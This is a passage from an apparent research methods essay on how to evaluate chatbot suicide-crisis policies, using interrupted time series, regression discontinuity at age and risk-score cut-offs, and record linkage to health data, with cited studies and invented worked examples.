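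Users can also evade a restriction that applies in only one place. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. The paper also used synthetic control and found that the use of tools to bypass the block rose. A Californian teenager who reaches a daily limit could disguise their location or open an account with an adult's age, so the measured effect would be smaller than the effect of a limit that nobody could evade.

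### Projecting the old course past a date

If a change reaches every state, researchers can still compare the outcome with its own past. An interrupted time series fits the course of the outcome before a date, extends it past that date and measures how far the actual figures depart from it. A common version is

Y(t) = a + b × t + c × After(t) + d × (t − T) × After(t) + season(t) + error

T is the date of the change, and After is 0 before T and 1 from T on. The coefficient b is the slope before the change, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in slope. Someone who expects a policy to work slowly should look mainly at d and say so before seeing the data.

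Suppose the number of teenagers treated for self-harm in a state has fallen by 5 a month for two years, reaching 880 in the month before a law takes effect, and is 820 a year later (again, invented numbers). A simple before-and-after comparison shows a 7% fall. If the earlier trend would have continued without the law, the number would have reached 880 − 12 × 5 = 820 anyway, and the law had no effect. If the earlier fall was instead a recovery from an unusually bad year, and that recovery had just ended, the number would have stayed at 880 without the law, which was therefore preventing 60 cases a month by then. The data from before the law can't show which explanation is right.

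Self-harm among teenagers follows the school year, and Adam's Law brings in its crisis duties on 1 July, at the start of the summer holidays. A study that compared June with July would find an improvement in most years even without the law, so researchers need several years of earlier data to learn the usual pattern. They also have to account for neighbouring months, which tend to resemble each other. Ten bad months in a row may reflect one lasting cause, and treating them as ten independent pieces of evidence makes the result look more certain than it is.

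### A song and a television series

The most encouraging precedent is a hip hop song that the American rapper Logic released in April 2017, with the phone number of the national suicide helpline as its title. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic's hip hop song '1-800-273-8255' with Lifeline calls and suicides in the United States*, used Twitter posts to identify the 34 days when the song got most attention, which followed its release and performances at the MTV Video Music Awards and the Grammys. They modelled the usual daily course of calls and suicides, then compared the actual numbers on those days with the model's predictions.

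The helpline received 9,915 more calls than expected, a rise of 6.9%. There were 245 fewer suicides than expected (95% confidence interval 36 to 453), a fall of 5.5%. The three peaks in the song's popularity make an unrelated cause less likely, because it would have had to coincide with more than one of them. Researchers can't make that check for a chatbot policy that starts on one date and stays in place.

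The estimated fall in suicides warrants caution. It amounts to one fewer suicide for every 40 extra calls, which seems too large an effect for the calls alone to explain. The song tells the story of a caller who recovers, so it may also have helped people who never rang. The estimate is also less certain than a standard power calculation would suggest. About 4,450 suicides were expected in those 34 days, and if they varied only by independent chance, the margin of error would be about 130 either way. The published margin is about 210 because daily suicides vary for other reasons as well.

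The Netflix drama *13 Reasons Why*, about a teenage girl's suicide, is a less happy precedent. It was released on 31 March 2017. In *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates in the United States* (2019), Bridge and colleagues analysed monthly suicides from 2013 to 2017. Among people aged 10 to 17, the rate in April 2017 was 29% higher than expected given the season and a rising trend. Bridge and colleagues estimated 195 additional deaths in this age group by the end of the year. Older age groups showed no significant change.

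Two details don't fit simple imitation. The rise was mainly among boys, although the main character is a girl, and the rate was already above the forecast in March, before the series came out. Bridge and colleagues note that Netflix advertised the series heavily that month, which might explain the early rise.

In *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide following release of 13 Reasons Why*, Romer (2020) removed the national trend in suicide and the correlation between neighbouring months. He found that the rise among boys was no larger in April than in March, and he found no effect in later months. The evidence for girls was inconclusive. He argued that monthly national totals are a poor basis for attributing harm to the show.

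The two analyses used much the same deaths, and the answer depended on how the researchers modelled what would have happened anyway. In an invented example, average monthly deaths over four years were 100, 102, 106 and 112, followed by 120 in the year of a release. A straight line fitted to the first four years predicts 115 for the fifth, which leaves an excess of 5 deaths a month, or 60 over the year. But the yearly increases were 2, 4 and 6, and a curve that continues this pattern with an increase of 8 predicts 120, which leaves no excess. Four points are far too few to choose between the line and the curve.

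I find Romer's criticism persuasive for the later months, because a forecast gets less reliable the further ahead it runs. It doesn't settle whether the series caused some deaths in April. Researchers studying a chatbot policy should publish their model of the earlier trend before they see any data from after the policy took effect, and report how the result changes if they assume other reasonable trends.

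### The fall in emergency visits

A recent American trend shows how much that choice matters. In June 2026, Singichetti and colleagues at the CDC reported on visits for suspected suicide attempts at 3,184 emergency facilities. Between 2021 and 2025, these visits fell by 7.0% as a share of all emergency visits. The share fell by 20.8% among people aged 12 to 17 but rose in every age group from 26 up, with increases ranging from 1.4% to 15.2%.

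The overall rate fell only because emergency visits for any reason rose by 9%. The monthly number of visits for suspected attempts rose slightly, from 13,668 to 13,889. Among teenagers, the number of visits for suspected attempts fell along with the rate, dropping 13% from 3,800 to 3,295 a month. Alabama Public Radio's *Teen suicide is on the decline, new federal data shows* (2025) reports that in a federal household survey, the proportion of 12-to-17-year-olds who had attempted suicide also fell, from 3.6% in 2021 to 2.7% in 2024.

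Suspected attempts fell by a fifth, but about four-fifths of that fall had happened by 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year. The fall is therefore weak evidence that chatbots or their safeguards helped, though an AI company could easily present it as good news about its product. The fall also started from an unusually high level. In early 2021, emergency department visits for suspected attempts at ages 12 to 17 were 39% above their level two years before, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Young people drove spike in ED visits for suspected suicide attempts* (2021). Much of the later improvement may be recovery from the pandemic.

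A critic of chatbots could use the same figures for the opposite claim. The teenage share reached its lowest point in 2024, at 73.3 per 10,000 emergency visits, and rose to 78.9 in 2025. Whether 2025 was a good or bad year depends on what one thinks would otherwise have happened:

| Assumption about 2025 at ages 12 to 17 | Expected share per 10,000 visits | How the actual 78.9 compares |
|---|---|---|
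| The same as in 2021 | 99.6 | 21% lower |
| The average of 2022 to 2024 | 78.1 | 1% higher |
| The same as in 2024 | 73.3 | 8% higher |
| The straight line through 2022 to 2024, continued | 68.5 | 15% higher |
| The straight line through 2021 to 2024, continued | 62.6 | 26% higher |

None of these estimates the effect of chatbots. The steepest line is the least believable, because it extends the decline from a pandemic spike as if that rate were permanent. Still, a researcher who chose the trend after seeing the result could report anything from a large benefit to a large harm. The rise from 2024 to 2025 comes mostly from a smaller denominator, since the number of teenage visits for suspected attempts went up by only 2%.

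Using adults as a comparison group would increase the error. Between 2021 and 2025, the share of visits involving suspected attempts fell by 20.7 per 10,000 among teenagers and rose by 0.5 per 10,000 among people aged 26 to 34. A difference-in-differences analysis would attribute a reduction of about 21 suspected attempts per 10,000 visits to any policy for teenagers introduced in that period, although the trends plainly weren't parallel. A study of state laws would also need trends for individual states, which Singichetti and colleagues did not examine.

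### Other sharp dates

Some changes by companies are more abrupt than any law. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced in *Taking Bold Steps to Keep Teen Users Safe on Character.AI* that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a two-hour daily limit until then. This is a bigger change than a new hotline message, so its effect is easier to detect. But a study of it would measure the effect of losing a companion, which might be quite different from the effect of a better reply in a crisis. The four weeks of warning also leave no clear start date for the effect, since some teenagers will have left or become upset as soon as they heard.

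When a company retires a model, the replies its users get change on a known date. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but after complaints it restored the model for paying users within days. Researchers could compare paying users' behaviour while GPT-4o was unavailable with their behaviour in the days before and after. But other things changed along with the crisis policy, so the comparison would not isolate the policy's effect.

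Outages have the best timing for a natural experiment, because server faults are unrelated to how users feel. But they are too short for studying deaths. About 56 people die by suicide in the United States in an average ten hours, and that number varies by around 15 either way by chance alone. Helpline calls are more promising. If a helpline normally got 2,000 calls in those ten hours (an invented figure), a study would have a good chance of detecting a rise of about 6%. A rise would suggest that some people use chatbots in place of a helpline, which would help in judging referrals but wouldn't test any particular policy.

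JCOTS found little scientific evidence that chatbot design causally affects emotional harm across a population. Helpline records from around these dates could provide some, with little risk to privacy, because researchers need only hourly or daily totals.

### The argument from national suicide rates

In *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Omary and Huddleston (2026) use American suicide rates to argue against a bill that would bar minors from companion chatbots. They point out that the rates climbed from about 2000, then levelled off and fell modestly after 2018, even as chatbots reached nearly every teenager. If chatbots were a meaningful driver of adolescent suicide, they argue, "the curves should have moved together."

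This argument does count against a very large effect. About half of American adults use chatbots. If using one raised a person's risk of suicide by a fifth, and users were otherwise like everyone else, the national total of suicides would be about 10% higher than without chatbots, or more than 4,000 extra deaths a year. An increase that large would be visible unless something else had prevented a similar number of deaths.

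The argument can't rule out smaller effects, including ones that would matter a lot. If chatbots had caused 200 suicides in 2024, that would have been 0.4% of the year's total, which can vary by about 430 either way by chance alone. The curve would look the same if chatbots had prevented 200 suicides. The period is also a poor test because ChatGPT didn't exist for most of the first five years after 2018, and the rate might have fallen faster without ChatGPT.

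Omary and Huddleston's own case for chatbots has the same problem. They suggest that for every suicide linked to a chatbot there may be dozens of unseen good outcomes, and cite a study of over 1,000 Replika users in which 30 reported that their companion had saved them from suicide. If chatbots were preventing suicides on a large scale, the curves should show that too. A flat line could mean that chatbots have no effect, or that they cause many deaths and prevent about as many. Anyone who draws conclusions from these curves would also have to count the rise in teenagers' suspected suicide attempts in 2025 as evidence against chatbots, and that evidence would be just as weak.

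The claim that restricting minors' access to chatbots will prevent suicide is a hypothesis rather than a finding. But a crisis policy might prevent suicides even if chatbots don't cause them. A helpline can save someone whose despair comes from losing a job, and a chatbot's reply might do the same.

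## Regression discontinuity at an age limit or a risk score

A regression discontinuity study compares people just on either side of a cut-off that decides who gets a policy. Both groups live through the same months, so a national trend affects them equally. Chatbot crisis policies offer at least two possible cut-offs. ChatGPT's teen protections end at 18, and a detector that scores conversations for suicide risk may trigger a review or an alert above a set score. Two searches of preprints found no regression discontinuity study of a chatbot, but researchers have used the design to study the American drinking age and letters sent to doctors whose patients had high depression scores.

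### How the design works

The running variable is the measurement that determines who gets treated. *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2025) discusses an example in which it is the result of a blood test for signs of a clot in the lungs. Guidelines typically recommended a scan with a contrast dye if the result was above 500, and researchers wanted to know whether the dye damages the kidneys. Patients above the cut-off were about ten years older on average than those below it, so comparing everyone who had the scan with everyone who didn't would mislead. But a patient who scores 505 is much like one who scores 495, and the age difference was much smaller near the cut-off.

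The key assumption is continuity: without the treatment, the average outcome would not jump at the cut-off. Kidney function can get steadily worse as the test result rises, as long as it doesn't suddenly drop at 500 for some other reason. If continuity holds, the effect at the cut-off is

average outcome just above − average outcome just below

Few people are exactly at the cut-off, so researchers fit a straight line to the outcomes on each side and compare the two lines' values at the cut-off. They use only people within a certain distance of it, called the bandwidth. A wider bandwidth makes the estimate more precise because it includes more people, but a straight line may fit badly over the wider range. According to *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019), researchers most often choose the bandwidth that minimises the estimate's expected squared error, which accounts for both imprecision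 and the bias from a poor fit.

In a sharp design, everybody gets the treatment the rule prescribes. The scan study was fuzzy, because doctors did not always follow the guidelines. In a fuzzy design, researchers divide the jump in the outcome by the jump in the share of people treated. Crossing the cut-off changed long-term kidney function by −0.1 units, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 1.1. After the division, the estimated effect of the scan was −0.4, with an interval from −4.9 to 4.0, which is about four times as wide. This estimate applies only to patients who had the scan because they were above the cut-off, and it requires that crossing the cut-off affects the outcome only through the scan.

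The comparison fails if people can choose which side of the cut-off they fall on. The usual check is a density test, which looks for a jump in the number of people at the cut-off. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) describes a simple version that compares the counts in a narrow window. Suppose that, going by the birth dates on their accounts, 10,000 users are less than a month short of 18 and 11,000 turned 18 less than a month ago. If users were equally likely to fall on either side, each count would typically differ from 10,500 by only about 70, so some users have probably lied about their age. According to *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026), the design remains valid if people can influence their score but can't control it precisely. For example, a student can study harder for an exam but can't ensure a 60 rather than a 59.

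Cattaneo and Titiunik list other checks. Characteristics that people had before the treatment shouldn't jump at the cut-off, and the outcome shouldn't jump at made-up cut-offs where no rule changes.

### Deaths at the drinking age

The best-known study of an age limit and mortality uses the US drinking age of 21. Carpenter and Dobkin (2009), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, found that recent drinking days jumped by 21% at that age and the death rate by 9%. The working-paper version (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2007) put the jump in suicides at 15%. Dividing the jump in the death rate by the jump in drinking days, as in a fuzzy design, they estimated that 10% more drinking days raise mortality by about 4.3%. This assumes that turning 21 affects deaths only through the number of drinking days, and not, for example, through drinking in bars instead of at home.

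*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) warns that we may not be able to blame alcohol for a jump in mortality at 21 if mortality would have jumped then anyway, and that this is hard to check. *Effects of minimum legal drinking age on alcohol and marijuana use* raises the possibility that people drink more around 21 because they leave education or start full-time work, but considers this an unlikely explanation for a sharp jump. I agree, because few people make these changes exactly on their birthday, and a gradual change around the cut-off would alter the slope of the fitted lines without creating a gap between them.

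The suicide result may not be stable. DeSimone found in *Alcohol-Induced Deaths & the Minimum Legal Drinking Age* that the jump in suicides has shrunk substantially since the financial crisis. If the effect of a drinking age can change that much, an estimate for a chatbot policy could be out of date by publication, since the company may revise the policy several times a year.

### Turning 18 on ChatGPT

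A user who gave OpenAI their real date of birth should leave ChatGPT for Teens at 18. They then lose the teen limits and parental alerts, and can sign up for Trusted Contact. Because these changes happen together, a study at this cut-off can't isolate the effect of parental alerts.

Much else changes at 18. People gain the legal right to make most of their own decisions, including about medical treatment their parents may not know about. In many health systems they move from child to adult mental-health services, and some lose care as a result. Many also finish school around this age, but mostly in the summer with their class, so this is less of a problem than changes tied to the birthday. In Britain and Australia, 18 is also the age at which people can buy alcohol. If alcohol has the effect there that Carpenter and Dobkin found in America, suicides would rise at 18 even if ChatGPT's policy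 had no effect. American data would avoid this problem because the drinking age there is 21.

Researchers can reduce the others by measuring the gap at 18 before the launch as well, and subtracting it. Suppose that before ChatGPT for Teens, the yearly rate of hospital-treated self-harm was 5 per 100,000 lower just under 18 than just over. After the launch, it is 12 per 100,000 lower. In addition, 85% of users just under 18 are in the teen mode, as are 10% of those just over, whom the software has mistaken for minors. Exposure therefore jumps by 75 percentage points, and the estimated effect of the teen mode is

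(−12 − (−5)) / 0.75 = −7 / 0.75 ≈ −9 per 100,000

(All these numbers are invented.) The result applies to users who leave the teen mode because they turn 18. It is correct only if the other changes at 18 had the same effect before and after the launch. That would be false if, say, a health service reorganised its adult clinics that year. Parents could already link accounts before August 2026, so the earlier gap includes some protection, and the −9 would measure what the new mode added.

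The outcome and the exposure also have to be measured for the same people. If the self-harm rates come from hospital records for everyone of that age, and only 60% of them use ChatGPT, the jump in exposure is 45 percentage points rather than 75, and the effect on each affected user is about −16 per 100,000. This version poses little privacy risk because nobody would have to match individual records. Hospitals could supply the number of cases by age in months, and OpenAI could supply the share of users in the teen mode.

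This design would also need far more data than exist. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, so roughly two million are within six months of the cut-off on each side. At a self-harm rate of 700 per 100,000, the American figure for ages 15 to 17, national records for the year before the launch and the year after would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a change in the gap of about 66 per 100,000. That figure allows for fitting sloping lines instead of comparing averages, which roughly doubles the margin of error. The change in the example is 7 per 100,000, which would be too small to detect reliably even with perfect data on the whole country.

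More common outcomes are more promising. *The Psychological Gains from COVID-19 Vaccination* (2021) used a survey from March 2021, when about 45% of people just below the age limit for early vaccination had been vaccinated and about 90% of people just above it. The share of people in mental distress also showed a visible break at that age. Researchers could survey 17- and 18-year-olds about distress, or about whether they had told anyone about suicidal thoughts.

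### False birth dates and guessed ages

A 16-year-old who wants the adult version of ChatGPT can enter a birth date that makes them 18. If researchers use the ages in OpenAI's account data, the group just over 18 will include younger teenagers who wanted to avoid the limits and who may differ from honest users in other ways. The density test might reveal the false ages but wouldn't show which accounts to remove.

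True ages from health records or a survey are better, because false birth dates then don't put people on the wrong side of the cut-off. They still reduce the jump in exposure, though. If so many teenagers lied that the jump was 25 percentage points instead of 75, an effect of −9 would produce a gap of only about −2, and researchers would need nine times as many people to detect it.

OpenAI's age estimates blur the cut-off further, because they draw on what people discuss and when they use ChatGPT, which few people change on their 18th birthday. If OpenAI relied on the estimates alone, the share of users in the teen mode might fall gradually between ages 16 and 20, without the jump at 18 that the design needs.

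But the age estimates could provide a better cut-off. If the software calculates a probability that each user is under 18 and switches on the teen mode above some value, researchers could compare users just on either side of that value. No law or health service changes at that value. The design would be fuzzy, because adults can leave the teen mode by verifying their age, and it would estimate the effect only for users whose age is hard to guess. I would still prefer it to using the birthday, though only OpenAI could supply the data.

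Birthdays themselves can also affect suicide risk. *Birthday Blues* reports that men's suicide risk was 39% higher on their birthday, especially from age 35. The effect may be small at 18, but researchers can easily repeat the analysis without the days around the birthday, which statisticians call a "donut hole" check.

South Korea might offer a second age to test, but it is unclear whether the minimum age of 19 for Trusted Contact there applies to users or only to the contacts they nominate. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults*, gives 19 as the minimum age for the feature, while OpenAI's announcement applies the limit to the contact. A footnote in OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* also says that trusted contacts in Korea must be 19 or older, although its asterisk appears next to the user's minimum age too. If the limit applies to users, Korean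 teenagers would leave the teen mode at 18 but couldn't use Trusted Contact until 19, so researchers could study the two changes separately. Because 19 is also the age of legal adulthood in South Korea, they would again need to subtract any gap in outcomes at 19 that existed before the launch. If the limit applies only to contacts, turning 19 doesn't change a user's access to the feature, and this test wouldn't work.

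### A cut-off in a detector's score

Suppose a detector gives each conversation a score from 0 to 1, and the company sends conversations scoring at least 0.80 to human reviewers. This number is only an example, because OpenAI hasn't published one for ChatGPT. People whose conversations score 0.79 and 0.81 should be at almost the same risk, and users can't see the scores, so they can't aim for one side of the cut-off. This makes the score a cleaner cut-off than an age limit, provided that the company doesn't also use 0.80 to trigger other features.

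The study requires the company to keep exact scores, including those below the threshold, because a list of flagged users contains no comparison group. The company also needs to log the detector version and threshold in force, what the user saw, what the reviewer decided and when any alert went out. If engineers lowered the threshold to 0.75 for a month and nobody recorded it, researchers would count reviewed users as unreviewed.

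Human review makes the design fuzzy, because reviewers will decide that some conversations above the threshold don't need an alert. Suppose that crossing the threshold raises the share of users whose trusted contact gets an alert from 0% to 40%, and lowers the share who later need hospital treatment for self-harm from 2.0% to 1.8%. The effect per alert would be

−0.2 / 0.4 = −0.5 percentage points

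However, this calculation is probably wrong for Trusted Contact. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a user whose conversation goes to review always gets a notice that their contact may be told. That notice might lead the user to call the contact, or to stop confiding in ChatGPT, even if the reviewer sends no alert. Part of the −0.2 could come from the notice. Researchers should report the −0.2 as the effect of crossing the threshold, which is a correct description whether the notice or the alert caused it, and treat the effect per alert as a guess.

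Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.8% would require more than half a million people with scores near the threshold. ChatGPT may have that many such users over a year, but probably not among those who have named a contact.

### Scoring the same person many times

A detector may score the same person dozens of times, so researchers have to decide which score to use. Using the highest score can give badly wrong estimates, even though it shows whether the person ever crossed the threshold.

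Comparing users by their highest score will make the alert look less helpful than it was, or even harmful, because an alert can change later scores. If the threshold is 0.80, a user who scores 0.81 on Monday triggers an alert to a friend. The friend visits, and on Tuesday the user scores 0.30 instead of the 0.95 they would have scored without the visit. Their highest score is 0.81, just above the threshold. Another user with the same troubles scores 0.79 on Monday, triggers no alert and scores 0.95 on Tuesday. Their highest score is 0.95, too far from the threshold to count in the comparison. The group just above 0.80 therefore includes people who were about to get much worse, but the group just below excludes them.

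Hait (2026), in *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, calculates this bias for hospital alerts. In one mathematical example, an alert that cuts the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points appears to raise it by 1 point. A narrower bandwidth doesn't help, because the bias comes from which people are in each group. The density test doesn't detect the bias in this example either, because the alert raises some people's later scores and lowers others', and the changes cancel out in the counts. If alerts can only lower later scores, or only raise them, a perfectly smooth density rules out the bias. Hait cites a 2024 evaluation that used the maximum score to study an AI-based alert for deteriorating hospital patients, but doesn't reassess its result.

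His remedy is to use the first score. In the same example, half of the people just below the threshold at the first assessment cross it at the second. Crossing at the first assessment therefore raises the share who ever get an alert from 50% to 100%, and lowers the risk by 2 points. Dividing −2 by 0.5 gives the correct effect of −4 points. This works if a late alert helps as much as an early one, which is doubtful in a suicidal crisis.

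A user's first conversation with a chatbot is usually about homework or a recipe and gets a risk score close to zero. Researchers could instead use each user's first score within a narrow band around the threshold, as long as the user had not crossed the threshold before, so that no earlier alert can have influenced the score.

### A letter to the doctor

*Can routine assessment of older people's mental health lead to improved outcomes* (Baird, Byrne and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a study of a risk-score alert. Participants in a British trial on preventing falls filled in a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 15. If someone scored 10 or more, the trial staff wrote to their GP and recommended a consultation. The design was almost perfectly sharp, since the letter went out for 51 of the 52 people who scored that high. Participants had not known that a high score would trigger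 a letter, so they had no reason to adjust their answers.

Six months later, people above the cut-off scored 1.08 points lower than the researchers' straight-line model predicted (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 1.83). Baird and colleagues conclude that the letters significantly reduced depression, but I don't think the data can support this. Only 27 people scored 10 or 11, and 44 scored 8 or 9, so the estimate depends mostly on a line fitted to hundreds of people with few symptoms. When the researchers fitted a different curve on each side of the cut-off, the letters appeared to raise depression scores by 1.08 points, and this model fitted the data about as well. People just above the cut-off also reported worse general health than those just below. A chatbot company would have far more users near its threshold, but it should still publish the results for several bandwidths and curves.

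### REACH VET

Since 2017, the US Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET programme has used an algorithm to find patients at high risk of suicide. Each month the algorithm scores patients from their health records and flags those who enter the top 0.1% at their facility. Clinicians then review these patients' care and try to contact them. The 0.1% cut-off seems well suited to regression discontinuity, but the programme's evaluators used other methods.

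McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues used triple differences in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (2021), subtracting one difference-in-differences estimate from another. For the first estimate, they compared patients who entered the top 0.1% of risk scores with patients in the rest of the top 0.3%, who were not in the programme, over the six months before and after. For the second, they ran the algorithm on records from 2014 and 2015, when the programme did not exist.

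The second estimate was necessary because of regression to the mean, which is strong here because the algorithm counts past suicide attempts. Even in 2014 and 2015, the share of top-tier patients with a documented attempt fell by 7 percentage points between the two six-month periods. With the programme it fell by 10. Among patients just below the top tier, the falls were 3 and 4 points. The estimated effect is

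(−10 − (−4)) − (−7 − (−3)) = −2 percentage points

McCarthy and colleagues' main estimate, adjusted for age and sex, is −5 points (95% confidence interval from −6 to −3). The adjustment more than doubles the effect, which is surprising because the groups hardly differed in age or sex, so I would put more weight on the unadjusted estimate of −2 points. Both estimates suggest that the programme reduced attempts. The true reduction may be larger, because clinicians paying extra attention may have recorded attempts they would otherwise have missed.

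The programme has no demonstrated effect on deaths. *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) compared the same tiers before and after it began, using 266,246 observations. Suicide risk was 25% higher with the programme over 12 months and 8% lower over 24 months, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 24-month result is compatible with a range from 32% fewer suicides to 24% more. Dent and colleagues estimate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over 12 months.

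A regression discontinuity study would compare patients ranked just inside the top 0.1% with those just outside. It would not depend on the parallel trends assumption, which failed for most outcomes in McCarthy and colleagues' data, but it would have even less power. Of the 30,288 top-tier patients whose cause of death the team could check, only 84 died by suicide within six months, and only some of those 84 would have been near the cutoff. The design would also be fuzzy, because staff reached about a third of flagged patients at the start of the programme and about 60% by the end of 2018.

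An estimate at that threshold would apply to few of the patients who die by suicide. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* found that the model misses 98.1% of suicide deaths among the administration's patients. A result for patients near the threshold could help the administration decide whether to extend the programme from the top 0.1% to, say, the top 0.12%. It couldn't show whether calling everyone in the top 5% would help, or how much the calls help those with the highest scores. Similarly, a chatbot company that found a benefit at a threshold of 0.80 would have a reason to try 0.78, but would not know how an alert affects a user who scores 0.99.

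## Linking chat accounts to health and death records

A chatbot company can look up which users got a new crisis policy early or scored just above a risk threshold, but not which of them later went to hospital or died. Hospitals and death registries have records of those outcomes but usually not of chatbot use. Record linkage matches the two sets of records, so researchers can follow users from a flagged conversation to a hospital visit or death. Nobody seems to have published a study that links chat accounts to health records this way. The closest precedents linked hospital records to social media accounts or to data from a long-running British study of children.

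### From an invitation to a linked file

Suppose a company plans to give half its users in one country a new crisis policy, and a university wants to compare how many people in each half are hospitalized for self-harm. Before the change, the company shows a random sample of users an invitation to join the study. The sample should include people the detector has never flagged. If only flagged users got the invitation, anyone who saw it on a phone could infer that the owner had talked about suicide.

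The consent form states which records the researchers want, which years they cover and whether permission continues after death. Participants also have to show that the account is theirs. *Variations in Facebook Posting Patterns Across Validated Patient Health Conditions* describes how researchers handled both steps with Facebook users in an American emergency department. An assistant went through a written consent form with each patient. After a further screen listed what the study's app would collect, the patient logged in to Facebook and added the app.

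Participants in the chatbot study would next enter their name, birth date, address and, if they have one, health-service number. The company's records are a poor substitute because an account may hold little more than an email address and an unverified birth date.

A separate organisation, usually called a trusted third party, does the matching. The company sends it the participants' identifiers with a random study number for each, but no conversations. The health agency sends its patients' identifiers, also with random numbers, but no diagnoses. The third party works out which numbers belong to the same person and passes on only the pairs of numbers. The company and the agency can then remove all names and send their data under those numbers to the place where the researchers work.

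The Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC), which follows people born around Bristol in 1991 and 1992, relied on England's National Health Service (NHS) to link its members to their health records. *Using Data Linkage to Investigate Inconsistent Reporting of Self-Harm and Questionnaire Non-Response* (Mars, Cornish and colleagues, 2016) describes how an NHS body identified the members in a database of family doctors' records. The NHS body then sent an anonymised list of links to the database's own secure store for merging and analysis.

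In the chatbot study, each party would see only part of the data:

| | Names and birth dates | Chat data | Health data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third party | Yes | No | No |
| Health agency | Yes | No | Yes |
| Researchers | No | Dates of flags and policy version | Dates and types of outcome |

The third party still learns that everyone on the company's list uses the chatbot. If the list included only flagged users, the third party would also learn that they had been flagged, which is much more sensitive. This is another reason to include unflagged users.

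The researchers work in a secure environment, a server where they can analyse records but can't copy them out. Staff check each result before it leaves and usually hide very small counts, since a table showing one 17-year-old in a small town could identify that person. Researchers rarely need to read what participants wrote. For *Active night-time tweeting is associated with meaningfully lower mental wellbeing*, Joinson, Haworth and colleagues (2025) linked 623 ALSPAC participants to their Twitter accounts and received almost 1.5 million tweets with all the text removed and the times given only in one-hour windows. A study of a crisis policy could likewise use only the date of each flag, the policy version in force and a note of any banner or alert.

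### Deciding whether two records are the same person

Exact matching links two records only if the chosen fields are identical. It works well when both databases hold the same official number. The NHS matched 99% of ALSPAC's members to its central register this way, using their NHS number, name, birth date and postcode. American hospitals share no such number, and without one, exact matching fails for many people who have moved house, changed their surname or signed up as Kate instead of Katherine.

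Probabilistic matching adds up the evidence from each field. In the method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969, m is the chance that a field agrees when two records belong to the same person, and u is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. The field adds

log₂(m / u) if it agrees, or log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u)) if it disagrees

to the pair's score. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person. With invented probabilities, the weights might be:

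| Field | Agrees for the same person (m) | Agrees for different people (u) | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 99% | 1 in 25,000 | +14.6 | −6.6 |
| Surname | 95% | 1 in 500 | +8.9 | −4.3 |
| First name | 90% | 1 in 100 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Postcode | 80% | 1 in 10,000 | +13.0 | −2.3 |

Suppose a participant called Maria Novak has the same name and birth date as a patient in a national register of 60 million people, but a different postcode. The score is 14.6 + 8.9 + 6.5 − 2.3 = 27.7, which multiplies the odds of a match by about 210 million. Before the fields are compared, the odds that a given patient is this participant are only about 1 in 60 million. The comparison raises them to about 3.5 to 1, so more than a fifth of such matches would be with a stranger. If the postcode agreed as well, the odds would be over 100,000 to 1.

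The method usually assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently, but this assumption fails in families. Twins who live together share a birth date, surname and postcode, so even with different first names they would score 33.2, which corresponds to odds of about 160 to 1 that they are the same person.

Researchers normally accept pairs of records that score above a high threshold, reject those that score below a lower one, and have staff check the rest. Stricter thresholds produce fewer false matches but miss more true ones.

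The organisations can also match people without exchanging readable names. Each converts its identifiers into codes with the same secret key, and the third party compares the codes. Encoding each name as a whole allows only exact matching, because changing Novak to Nowak changes the entire code. To tolerate misspellings, the organisations can encode each pair of neighbouring letters separately. Novak and Nowak then share two of their four pairs, "no" and "ak". However, this method also makes it easier for an attacker to identify people from the codes.

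### What a wrong match does

In a hypothetical study, 1.0% of users under the old policy and 0.8% under the new one need hospital treatment for self-harm, so the new policy prevents a fifth of cases. If false matches then give two in every 1,000 users a stranger's self-harm record, the measured rates rise to 1.2% and 1.0%. The difference is still 0.2 percentage points, but the ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.83, so the policy seems to prevent only a sixth of cases. By the usual formula, the study would also need about 86,000 participants instead of 70,000 to detect the effect.

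Missed matches distort the ratio less than false matches do. If the linkage misses a tenth of the true hospital records in both groups, the measured rates are 0.90% and 0.72%, and the ratio is still 0.80. The difference shrinks from 0.20 to 0.18 percentage points. For an outcome as rare as self-harm, researchers who mainly want the ratio should therefore prefer a strict matching rule, even if it misses some people.

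This advice depends on the errors being equally common in both groups. If excellent patient records let the linkage find every case in the early group's country, but it misses a fifth of cases in the late group's country, a policy with no effect will appear to raise self-harm by a quarter. Using the same matching rule for everyone won't prevent this. Researchers can look for the problem by asking a sample of people in each group about past hospital visits and checking how many of those visits the linkage finds.

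A user with no matching hospital record may have stayed out of hospital, or the matching may have failed. Excluding these users would mostly remove healthy people. Mars and colleagues kept all 3,027 people whose hospital records they had tried to find, whether or not they found any.

### Who agrees to take part

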